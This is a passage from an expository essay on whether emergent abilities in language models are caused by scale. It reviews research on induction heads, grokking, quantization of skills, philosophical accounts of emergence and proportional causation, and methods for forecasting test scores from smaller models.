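If a causal claim names a circuit, researchers can test predictions that they couldn't get from a plot of scores alone. If large models have an ability because they form a certain circuit, disabling the circuit in a large model should remove the ability, and building it into a small model should supply it. Researchers can also estimate how much of the effect of size is due to the circuit. Suppose a larger network forms the circuit in 70% of runs and a smaller one in 10%, and the circuit raises accuracy from 20% to 90%. The circuit then accounts for 0.6 ×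 70 = 42 points of the difference in average accuracy between the two networks. If the measured difference is 60 points, something else accounts for the other 18.

Finding a circuit doesn't prove that size produced it, since the larger model may also have had better text.

Berti and colleagues want to judge emergence by mechanisms instead of by the shape of a curve. They ask whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the circuit makes the individual parameters unnecessary for predicting the behaviour.

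### Two attention heads that copy

The best-known candidate is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed it as the main source of in-context learning in transformers. The work comes from the AI company Anthropic. Suppose a passage contains "Mr Dursley" and, some way later, "Mr" again. Two attention heads in different layers then do the following:

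1. The first head copies information from each token to the one after it, so the position of "Dursley" now also records that "Mr" came before.
2. The second head, the induction head, compares the current token, "Mr", with these records at all earlier positions and finds a match at "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which makes it more probable as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training. It also produces errors when an earlier pattern doesn't repeat. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears, and models predict "Potter" there less well after induction heads form.

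Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at many points in training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At 0.4, the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither the abrupt rise nor induction heads, as expected if an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

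That two things happen at once is still only a correlation. Perhaps the models were learning at that point to combine the outputs of different layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. The researchers therefore changed the architecture. Each position in a transformer has a key, a list of numbers that attention heads use to find matches. They replaced the key k at position j with a mixture,

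s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_{j−1},

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. A head can now match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner.

These models had 12 heads per layer, so the change added only 12 parameters to a one-layer network that already had millions. The ordinary one-layer model was limited by a missing step in a computation rather than a shortage of parameters. But the mixed keys make every computation that depends on the previous token easier, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of induction. Removing heads from trained models is a more specific test. In small attention-only networks, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all the in-context learning.

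In the same measurements, the in-context learning score after the abrupt change was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, which suggests that the score doesn't simply rise with size. The larger models predicted every token better, but gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens. Induction heads can explain why this kind of in-context learning appears between one layer and two, but not, by themselves, why few-shot arithmetic improved across the GPT-3 series, since even its smallest model had 12 layers.

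Later work fits this division. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that silencing the induction heads of two language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reduced their accuracy at predicting artificial sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Silencing the same number of other heads did little harm. The largest model may have had a second way of doing the task, or the researchers may have missed some of its induction heads.

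In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out the training process mathematically for a simplified two-layer transformer. It has 28 × width² parameters, so increasing the width from 100 to 1,000 raises the count from 280,000 to 28 million. Under their assumptions, which include starting every parameter at zero, training can move the network in only 19 independent directions, whatever its width. Three of these make up the induction head. When the researchers froze the other 16, the head formed slightly faster.

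The time it took to form grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context in this setting would quadruple the training needed. A developer who stopped too early might conclude that the network was too small when it only needed more training.

### Changing a structure during training

Disabling part of a trained network shows that the network now depends on it, but not that the network needed it in order to learn. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, intervened during training instead. They trained BERT-Base, a 12-layer network that predicts hidden words. During training, some of its attention heads abruptly came to specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between a noun and its adjective. Soon afterwards, the network began to improve at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

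The researchers then added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss on hidden words + λ × attention between grammatically related words.

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. When Chen and colleagues suppressed it throughout training, the later improvement in grammar did not occur. When they promoted it throughout, the network predicted words better early on but worse in the end. The best results came from suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps, though that advantage faded in longer runs. Suppressing it past about 6,000 steps, when the network was learning another strategy, did lasting damage. They infer that the two strategies compete.

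All these networks had the same number of parameters and the same training text, so neither can explain the differences. However, the penalty discourages attention between related words in general, and a network might need that attention for grammar whether or not it has specialized heads.

Among ordinary runs that differed only in their random seed, the strength of the structure didn't correlate with grammatical ability, so someone looking only for correlations would have missed the effect. A network may need a certain amount of the structure and gain nothing from more, in which case runs that all have enough would show no correlation.

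A single task can also depend on more than one mechanism. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters on several interleaved sequences of points. Each sequence has its own fixed rule for getting from one point to the next, and a label shows which sequence is starting or resuming. When a sequence resumes, the model needs the label to predict the first point. After that, it can identify the sequence from the points themselves.

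The model learned to continue a resumed sequence long before it could produce the first point, an ability that appeared abruptly after more than 10 million training examples. Given a deliberately wrong label, the fully trained model got the first point wrong but was hardly affected on the later ones. The researchers also removed as many of the network's roughly 33,000 connections as they could while preserving each skill. The first point needed 200 connections and the second point needed 40, with no overlap between the two sets. The 200-connection circuit had an error of 0.01 on the first point and 0.64 on the second, while the 40-connection circuit had errors of 0.32 and 0.02.

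They found something similar in OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. When the model was given examples of Spanish and English sentences labelled only "X" and "Y", its accuracy on the first token of a translation jumped at around 50,000 steps, while its accuracy on the second improved gradually. With the labels "Spanish" and "English", this difference between the two tokens disappeared. The model could already translate at that stage but couldn't infer from the examples that translation was the task. A test that scores only whole answers would show a single late jump when the last of the required mechanisms formed.

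### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, often abruptly, begins to solve new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

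The trained network adds by rotation, as a clock does. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for five different values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Trigonometric identities give it the sine and cosine of the combined angle for a + b. For each candidate answer c it then adds up

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the five values of k. If c is the right answer, every cosine is 1. With equal weights, the total is 5 for the right answer and about −2 for the number next to it. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network fell to chance. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before.

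Because they knew the algorithm, they could track how the network built it. They measured the loss with only the five key frequencies kept, and again with only those five removed. Both measures changed steadily well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. By then, the network had already built the general solution alongside the memorized answers. Accuracy jumped when weight decay, which shrinks the parameters, removed the memorized answers. Without weight decay or a similar setting, the network never grokked.

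Such hidden measures are better at explaining a jump in ability than at forecasting one. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. Researchers therefore have to see the ability before they can measure how it formed.

The same survey describes grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorizes and one that generalizes, in which weight decay favours the more efficient one. This gives dataset size a clear causal role. Suppose the weight-decay penalty is one unit for each memorized example and 2,000 units for the general rule, regardless of the number of examples. Weight decay then favours memorizing below 2,000 examples and the rule above that. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that several groups have looked for such a critical dataset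 size. The competition account also predicted that a network that had learned the rule would lose it if trained further on too little data, and experiments confirmed this.

These networks train on a few thousand examples, each repeated thousands of times. Large language models train on most of their text only once or a few times, so memorizing everything is less of an option, and the balance between the two circuits may be quite different.

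### Many sudden skills, one smooth loss

If networks acquire abilities abruptly, why does the loss fall so smoothly with size? Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark offer an answer in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A network either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful pieces first. The k-th most common piece is useful on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters has room for a number n proportional to N. The loss that remains comes from the pieces it lacks, and adding up their frequencies gives

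remaining loss ∝ n^−α ∝ N^−α.

That is a power law of the kind Kaplan and colleagues measured. Their exponent of 0.076 would require the frequencies to fall as k^−1.076.

An example with rounder numbers uses a steeper law. Suppose a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of all tokens need skill k, so half need the first skill, a sixth the second, a twelfth the third, and so on. These shares add up to 1. Each token that needs a skill the network lacks adds 1 to the loss, and the network must see 1,000 tokens that need a skill to learn it.

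| Skills learned | 9 | 99 | 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss above the minimum | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Score on a test of skill 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Score on a test of skill 500 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Training tokens needed | 90,000 | 9.9 million | 999 million |

Learning skill 100 lowers the loss above the minimum only from 0.0100 to 0.0099, too small a change to notice on a graph, while the score on a test of that skill rises from 0% to 100%. Each skill also has two thresholds, one in parameters and one in training tokens. A network with room for 50 skills never learns skill 99, however long it trains, but one with room for 5,000 learns it after 9.9 million tokens. The rarity of the skill determines both thresholds, much as in the experiments where common and rare material competed for a network's capacity.

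Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a set of artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task abruptly, while the average loss followed a power law. They also searched for quanta in a small Pythia language model by grouping tokens that move the parameters in similar directions during training. One group contained tokens that continue a numbered list, and another contained line breaks that start a new line at the right width. They call the evidence from language tentative, and a different way of grouping tokens might well produce different quanta.

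The theory also leaves out chance. In its simplest form, as in the table, every network with enough capacity learns a skill after the same number of tokens. But in the copying tasks that Baherwani and colleagues tested, size and chance both affected when a network learned and whether it learned at all.

### Combinations of skills

Most hard tasks need several skills at once. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, studies this by assuming that every piece of text draws on a random combination of skills. It takes the scaling law for loss as given, and assumes that a lower loss means fewer mistakes on questions about the text. Because the skills are mixed at random, a model that makes few mistakes overall can't be bad at many individual skills. The same argument limits how many combinations of skills it can be bad at.

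A simpler calculation, which treats errors as independent, illustrates the result. If a model fails at each skill 10% of the time, it succeeds at a two-skill task 81% of the time. If the failure rate halves to 5%, it succeeds at a four-skill task 81% of the time. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the number of skills a model can combine at the same success rate.

A model can't have practised most combinations of skills. A thousand skills make about eight trillion sets of five. If each passage drew on five skills, the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 could illustrate only a small fraction of those sets. On this theory, a model that becomes competent at the separate skills also becomes competent at unseen combinations of them, without special training on those combinations.

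Arora and Goyal explain how a lower loss could produce new combined abilities, but the weak point of their theory is that they assume more parameters and data lower the loss. They also don't describe what the network does when it combines two skills, so the theory predicts no particular circuit that a researcher could disable.

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions on a network's layers under which performance converges to a limit as parameters, data and training steps all grow without bound. It identifies emergent intelligence with that limit. By its analysis, designs like GPT-2 meet the conditions but designs like GPT-1 don't. Because the limit describes unbounded growth, it doesn't give the size at which a model will start to add three-digit numbers.

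### From a jump in training to a threshold in size

Because parameter count is fixed during a training run, an ability's sudden appearance partway through is no evidence about size by itself. It could still be related to a threshold across sizes, and an invented example shows how:

| Parameters | Tokens until the ability appears | Tested after 300 billion tokens | Tested after 2 trillion tokens |
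|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 trillion | Absent | Present |
| 10 billion | 400 billion | Absent | Present |
| 100 billion | 130 billion | Present | Present |

Anyone who trained all three models on 300 billion tokens would report a threshold between 10 and 100 billion parameters. The threshold disappears with longer training, because the smaller models also learn the ability, only more slowly. If the smallest model never learned it, as with the one-layer counting networks, which lacked the minimum capacity for their task, a threshold would remain however long the models were trained.

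Induction heads formed at a similar point in training in every ordinary model with at least two layers, so this sudden change required no minimum size beyond two layers. Size did affect timing in experiments by Daniels and colleagues, who trained networks of four sizes and found that the larger ones acquired each ability after fewer examples. However, networks of different sizes mostly acquired a given ability at about the same loss on held-out data. In one comparison, the ability to use a label appeared in all four at a loss of about 0.065, although in another the smallest network did not match the others. The overall pattern agrees with the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found in language models.

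To connect a jump during training with a threshold in size, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with several seeds each, save copies often, and keep training the small models until their loss stopped falling. They would then look for the same circuit in each model, disable it in the large ones and build it into the small ones. The mixed-key experiment comes closest to this, but it covers only the step from one layer to two.

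Results from small networks only partly carry over to large ones. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as correlational for large models. They saved 200 copies of each small model during training and about 15 of each large one, and they didn't remove heads from the large ones. Larger models also have more heads, which leaves more room for other circuits that might form at the same time. Such circuits may explain why the 3-billion-parameter model still beat chance without its induction heads.

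Models can also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. GPT-2 seems to have some induction heads that copy an earlier token's position and move one place along, so an intervention designed for the usual circuit could miss them. OpenAI has never released GPT-3's parameters, so outsiders can't search it for whatever circuit produced its jump in three-digit addition.

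## Whether scale explains a behaviour or only makes it possible

Even if researchers found the circuit that GPT-3 uses to add, they could still disagree about whether the model's size explains the ability. The network needed enough parameters to form the circuit, but it also needed training text that contained sums. Some people think size is the main explanation, while others regard it as a precondition and look for the explanation in the text or in the network's internal organization.

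### Can anyone refute the scaling hypothesis?

The scaling hypothesis, the view that attributes the most to size, holds that general learning methods gain abilities as their resources grow, without cleverer design. Its supporters point to chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where general methods with a lot of computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this "the bitter lesson" in 2019. Supporters add that the basic algorithms of deep learning date from the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, with larger datasets and graphics processors.

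The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate a weak version from a strong one. On the weak version, loss on unseen data falls as a power law in training compute. An experiment could refute this, since the loss might stop falling. But they find it uninteresting by itself, because people care about the loss mainly for what it suggests about abilities. On the strong version, new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

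1. More compute lowers a model's loss on text it hasn't seen.
2. Memorizing doesn't help with unseen text, so the model must have compressed the regularities in its training text.
3. A good enough compression includes a model of whatever produced the text, such as the people and events it describes.
4. A network with such a model can do new things.

Ilya Sutskever argued for the third step when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the second and third steps still need evidence. Learning theory links good prediction to simplicity, but it measures simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of functions can sort into two groups in every possible way. The family sin(ωx) has only one parameter, ω, but its VC dimension is infinite, because a wave with a high enough frequency can sort any number of suitably placed points in any way. Parameter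 count is therefore a poor guide to VC dimension, and neither measure shows whether a network has a model of the world. Liu and colleagues' look-up table is a problem for the second step because it had the best possible loss without compressing anything.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's main complaint is that the strong version doesn't predict which abilities will appear, or when. A supporter can count any new ability as confirmation and, if a larger model gains none, expect more from the next one. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want exact predictions, several scoring rules, and preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before the experiment. They also doubt that tests designed for people measure the same thing in a model. People who do well on one kind of reasoning test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests measure something in common. They argue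 that suitable tests of this kind are hard to identify for machines because nobody has a good theory of what machine intelligence is for.

A supporter can reply by naming an ability and a threshold. Du and colleagues' result implies that a new model trained on their corpus should start to score above chance on MMLU when its loss falls to about 2.2, which anyone who trains one can check. OpenAI also forecast some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of its compute. Rogers and Luccioni (2023) point out in *Position* that OpenAI knew the target in advance and had optimized its training for predictable scaling, whereas nobody had planned the surprising BIG-Bench results. The strong hypothesis can therefore be tested for one ability and one training recipe at a time. The general version could still be true, but its past successes support it less than they seem to, because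 almost any success would have counted in its favour.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that a sudden rise in a score isn't enough for emergence. It starts from the way physicists use the word. You could in principle predict how water flows by tracking every molecule, but fluid dynamics uses only a few bulk quantities, such as pressure. Physicists call this step from many detailed variables to a few summary ones coarse-graining. On this view, a property is emergent when a system has organized itself so that the summary variables are enough to predict what it does, whether or not the change was abrupt.

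Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence by where a system's organization comes from. In knowledge-out emergence, it comes from many simple parts interacting, as when quartz produces a voltage under pressure. In knowledge-in emergence, it comes from a complex environment, to which each part of the system adapts individually. Brains and economies are examples, and so are language models, because training sets every parameter in response to a huge body of human writing.

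A jump in a knowledge-in system may have a dull explanation: the text has been programming the network bit by bit. An ordinary program can also start working all at once when its author adds the last missing piece, and nobody calls that emergence. Scores can't rule this out, so Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network. They list five signs and expect at least some of them to be present. The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart, which adds by rotation, is a good test case:

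| Sign of emergence | One-layer network that adds by rotation | GPT-3 on three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Adding parts produces a new organization with a shorter description | Not tested, since the network had one size | Unknown; only the score rose |
| A rapid change leads to a new description | Yes, during training | Rise between two sizes, but no description |
| The network uses compressed representations | Yes: five frequencies cover 12,769 pairs | Unknown |
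| The network finds new basic elements to build from | Yes: sines and cosines | Unknown |
| What it learns on one task works on others | Only on new pairs within the same task | Unknown |

The tiny network is a stronger example of emergence than the most famous jump in the literature, and its size never changed. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a similar case, OthelloGPT. This transformer was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board, again without any scaling. They hesitate to call this emergence because later work described the representation as a "bag of heuristics", and because they think there is only weak evidence that the network uses it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, by contrast, describe the representation as causally relevant to the model's moves.

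The rotation network also shows that the label "knowledge-in" can apply even when a model's method is absent from its training data. The data contained sums and their answers but no trigonometry, so the method came from training a network of that design. Krakauer and colleagues can accept this, since they count flocking birds and the brain's visual filters as knowledge-in emergence. Their argument does not settle whether a model copied a particular ability from its training text.

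Other scientists use the word more broadly. The physicist McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, calls a property emergent if the whole has it and the individual parts don't. He adds that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for such novelty. By this standard, every skill of a neural network is emergent, because no single parameter can perform a task such as addition. The definition is clear, but it can't distinguish the abilities of large models from those of small ones.

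### Abilities that nobody can derive in advance

The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends emergence in neural networks on similarly broad grounds. Each artificial neuron simply weights its inputs, adds them up and applies a fixed function, but because that function is nonlinear, the effects of many neurons don't just add together. Networks are also extremely sensitive to their starting weights. In one experiment he cites, changing a single starting weight by about 10^−10 had the same effect as choosing all the starting values afresh. He concludes that nobody can work out a network's abilities from a description of its neurons, and that we can discover them only by training it. He calls an ability emergent if it depends on the neurons but belongs to none of them and can't be derived from them.

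None of these premises is about size. Havlík considers scaling essential for language models' abilities to appear, but he also lists architecture, data, training and prompts as causes. He imagines a world where people have only ever built very large models. Nobody there could define an ability by its absence from small models, but the models would have the same abilities, and those abilities would still have causes.

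He also answers researchers who attribute emergent abilities to in-context learning. He says that a prompt is just a pattern of inputs, and that nothing at the level of neurons distinguishes an example from a question. This reply is weak because an experimenter can remove the examples, keep the question and see whether the ability disappears, without examining any neurons.

The idea of an ability that can only be discovered by running the system comes from Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*. He considers a system of small parts and a rule D for how their states change. A large-scale state P is weakly emergent if and only if

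P can be derived from D and the external conditions, but only by simulation.

Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads and throws off smaller moving patterns. People had to run it to find out whether it grows for ever, and its growth stops after 1,103 steps. Bedau insists that even a being with unlimited computing power would have to go through the steps, so the need to run the pattern has nothing to do with human ignorance.

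In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers calls something weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. This definition is closer to how machine-learning researchers talk about emergence.

Bedau's notion of emergence is more modest than Havlík's. Bedau says that everything about the whole follows from the parts, though the derivation is long. Havlík calls the two levels irreducible to each other and doubts that physicists have fully derived even thermodynamics from the behaviour of particles. For a network, Bedau's D would be the rule by which training adjusts the parameters, and simulating it means doing the training. Forecasting a behaviour from smaller models wouldn't refute weak emergence, because the forecast extends a fitted curve and doesn't derive the behaviour from D.

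There are two reasons to doubt that network abilities generally meet Bedau's condition. First, Muşat and colleagues derived mathematically how an induction head forms in a simplified transformer, so in that case the result could be derived without simulating it. Second, an ability can be predictable even if it is sensitive to starting values. In the PolyPythias runs, models with different seeds disagreed on many individual questions but had similar accuracy on the easier tests.

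Bedau's requirement that there be no shortcut seems to conflict with Krakauer's requirement of a short description. Berenstain combines them in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, where a state is weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation and also has a compressed description. The rotation network may qualify. Nobody derived its five frequencies from the training rule, but once the network had learned them, a single formula described its behaviour. But the network has only one layer, so even this stricter notion gives size no special role. Rogers and Luccioni make the same point about the philosophers' broad sense of emergence, which fits a simple network that sorts reviews into positive and negative as well as it fits GPT-4.

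### What was in the text already?

Rogers and Luccioni found at least four uses of "emergent" in research on language models. Some researchers apply it to abilities that a model wasn't explicitly trained for, and others to whatever a model learned from its training text. Wei and colleagues use it for abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack. A stricter version of their definition also requires performance to rise sharply and unpredictably.

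Rogers and Luccioni argue that the first use of "emergent" is the interesting one, but that it is ambiguous. It might cover abilities whose training examples the developers simply didn't know about. In that case, training a model only reveals what was already on the web, and is a very expensive way to do so. For example, ChatGPT could produce plausible but often illegal chess moves, which is unsurprising because so many records of chess games are public. Alternatively, the term might cover only abilities that nothing in the training text could have taught. To show that an ability is emergent in this sense, researchers would have to compare the training text with the test, which they can't do when the text is secret. For open models, Rogers and Luccioni knew of no adequate method beyond searching for exact matches. They conclude that nobody has evidence of this kind of emergence, and that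 until someone does, learning from the data is the better explanation.

Writing new test questions doesn't solve this problem, because a new question can closely resemble one in the training data. In three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training data.

Their argument attributes the improvement to the text but still gives parameter count a causal role. If a small and a large model both trained on text resembling the test, they say, the large one should still do better because it has more capacity to learn from that text. They object only to treating size as a substitute for the text.

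They also doubt that the bitter lesson carries over from board games. A program can generate endless games of Go by playing itself, whereas a language model's new knowledge has to come from people. Reinforcement learning has since weakened this contrast, but only in subjects where a program can check the answers.

The best reply to Rogers and Luccioni is that the phrase "nothing that could have taught it" may or may not apply, depending on how narrowly one describes the ability. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. The training data was full of addition but had no examples of 40-digit addition. The same problem arises in describing the cause of an ability.

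### How much detail a cause should have

The philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon, Sophie, that has learned to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks at it. Saying she pecked because it was scarlet is too specific, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one, and saying she pecked because it was coloured is too general, since she wouldn't have pecked at a blue one. Redness is the proportional cause because it has just enough detail to account for the pecking. James Woodward restated the idea for variables. A cause is too coarse if one value of it can go with different outcomes depending on details it omits, and too fine if it distinguishes cases that all have the same outcome.

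"More compute" is often too coarse an explanation for a behaviour. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with nearly the same compute but had different MMLU scores. Krakauer and colleagues make a related point about plots that resemble phase transitions, which is that temperature is a single number, while "scale" stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a body of text, or both.

Listing the exact training documents, their order and the model's starting values gives more detail than is needed to explain its accuracy on the easier tests. A PolyPythias model of the same size would have had much the same accuracy with a different seed. Bedau warns that a step-by-step derivation can be full of accidental detail and hide a simpler explanation that also applies to other systems. But the right amount of detail depends on the outcome being explained, and the order of the documents may well matter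 when explaining why a model got one particular science question wrong.

Gu and colleagues' formula for the invented biographies comes close to a proportional cause, because it combines parameter count with how often a fact occurs in training. It implies that a model with 410 million parameters should be able to learn facts about ten times rarer than a model with 70 million can, or about eight times rarer with the exponent they measured. Saying that a model was large enough to learn facts this rare is a better explanation than saying that it was large, and it doesn't require listing the documents.

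Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a measure of this, as *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) recounts. Effective information is the number of bits that an outcome reveals about its cause when an experimenter sets every value of the cause equally often. They showed that a summary description can have more of it than a detailed one. Suppose a small model trained on documents in any of three orders ends up with one of three sets of wrong answers, at random, and a large model always gets everything right. With four equally common treatments (three small, one large), the effective information is

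2 − ¾ × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits.

If the description includes only model size and whether the answers are right, there are two treatments and the figure is 1 bit. This shorter description scores higher than the first only because large models make up half the runs in its case, compared with a quarter in the first. If they made up a quarter in both, both descriptions would give 0.81 bits. The order of the documents adds no information here, which is enough reason to leave it out.

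Proportionality is a standard for explanations. It is true that the triangle's scarlet colour made Sophie peck and that extra compute improved many models, but a true claim can still include too much or too little detail to help someone who wants to know what to change.

### Causes, conditions and contrasts

A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but an investigator will normally name the spark as the cause. John Stuart Mill thought this choice had no basis in nature, because the real cause is the whole set of conditions. In 1959 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people pick out whatever departs from the normal state of affairs. If a factory keeps oxygen out of a process and a fire starts after some leaks in, people would call the leak the cause.

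When GPT-3 came out, its size was unusual and training on web text was ordinary. Once several laboratories had models of that size, a developer stood out by having better text or a new kind of training. People could therefore start describing size as a background condition instead of a cause, without any change in how networks learn.

The distinction between explaining a behaviour and only making it possible is partly independent of convention. If size only makes a behaviour possible, adding more should stop helping once the network has the minimum. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, networks in one series needed three layers to succeed at all. The share of successful runs kept rising in larger networks, so extra size did more than permit success. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiments on adding 32 numbers, however, one layer run 12 times did almost as well as 12 separate layers,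 so additional parameters made almost no difference once there were enough processing steps.

For the rest, the answer depends on the comparison. "Why can this model do it?" is short for "Why can this model do it when that one can't?", and changing the second model changes the answer:

| Succeeds | Fails | What makes the difference | What stays in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, on three-digit sums | GPT-3 with 13 billion | Parameter count, or something that changed with it, such as depth | The training text |
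| 410-million-parameter model with 40% biographies in its text | Same size, 30% biographies | The mix of text | Parameter count |
| One-layer network with mixed keys, on in-context learning | Ordinary one-layer network | A small change of architecture | Nearly all the parameters, and the text |
| Six-layer network that learned the right grammar rule | Same network, another seed | Chance | Depth and text |

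The first two rows are consistent. When one recipe is used at two sizes, size is the natural explanation for the difference, and the training text is a background condition, like the oxygen. When two recipes are used at one size, the text is the natural explanation and size is the background condition. One can also compare a model with its own earlier state. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that small models abruptly acquire words of several characters during training. Their size didn't change during training, so it can't explain the timing, though a model with too few parameters might never have acquired those words.

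Whether raising the share of biographies from 30% to 40% helps a model of a given size is a matter of fact, not opinion, and so is whether adding parameters helps at a given share. The choice of comparison only determines which of these facts answers the question. Explanations based on size and on circuits can also be compatible. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* classifies explanations partly by the level of organization they address, and a circuit may be how the extra parameters have their effect.

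The 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than GPT-3 on BIG-Bench despite having fewer parameters, so a larger parameter count can't be the cause. The two models differed in so many other ways that nobody can say what the cause was.

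## Where correlation is enough: forecasts and legal compute thresholds

People can often predict a model's behaviour without knowing its cause, just as a sailor can forecast a storm from a barometer. She can't use the barometer to prevent the storm, and if she carries it up a mountain, she has to allow for altitude, which lowers the reading even in fine weather.

To forecast how a larger model with the same training recipe will behave, a developer needs only a correlation that continues to hold. If the recipe changes, the developer also has to know which parts of it the correlation depends on. A government that limits compute to prevent a dangerous ability needs a causal claim, because it expects that developers without the compute won't get the ability.

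### Extending a rise that has begun

Within one recipe, forecasts of test scores can be quite accurate. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. In the main series, every model had 20 training tokens per parameter, so each value of training compute C corresponded to one N and one D. They fitted

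−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the score after a correction for guessing, and A and α differ from test to test. Suppose ten times the compute halves −ln Q. Successive tenfold increases could then take a score from 0.4% to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. One smooth formula produces a curve that looks flat, climbs steeply and levels off.

The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 tests was 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 on the word problems of GSM8K. They excluded runs that scored less than five points above guessing from the fit, because those scores were too noisy. The method extends a rise that has already begun, so researchers can't use it to predict when flat scores will start to improve.

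### Forecasting an ability that no model has yet

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took on the harder task of predicting, from a small model alone, the point at which larger models begin to score above chance. They used OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many points in training. On four tests, the 3-billion-parameter models scored at or very near chance, while the larger models rose above it by the end of training.

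They described each test by a line with a bend in it:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. When they fine-tuned the copies on a test's practice questions, the rise began at a higher loss, which a model reaches earlier in training. More practice questions moved it earlier still. With m practice questions, the bend followed

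E(m) = k × (log m)^α + c.

The researchers fitted k, α and c to the fine-tuned small models. They then reduced m to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt to get a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

On all four tests, the forecast fell within 0.1 of the true loss. The researchers then removed the later copies to see how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could forecast the rise using models with about a quarter of the compute of the first model to show it. On the other two tests, one of common sense and one of grammar, they needed models with about half the compute of the first model to show the rise.

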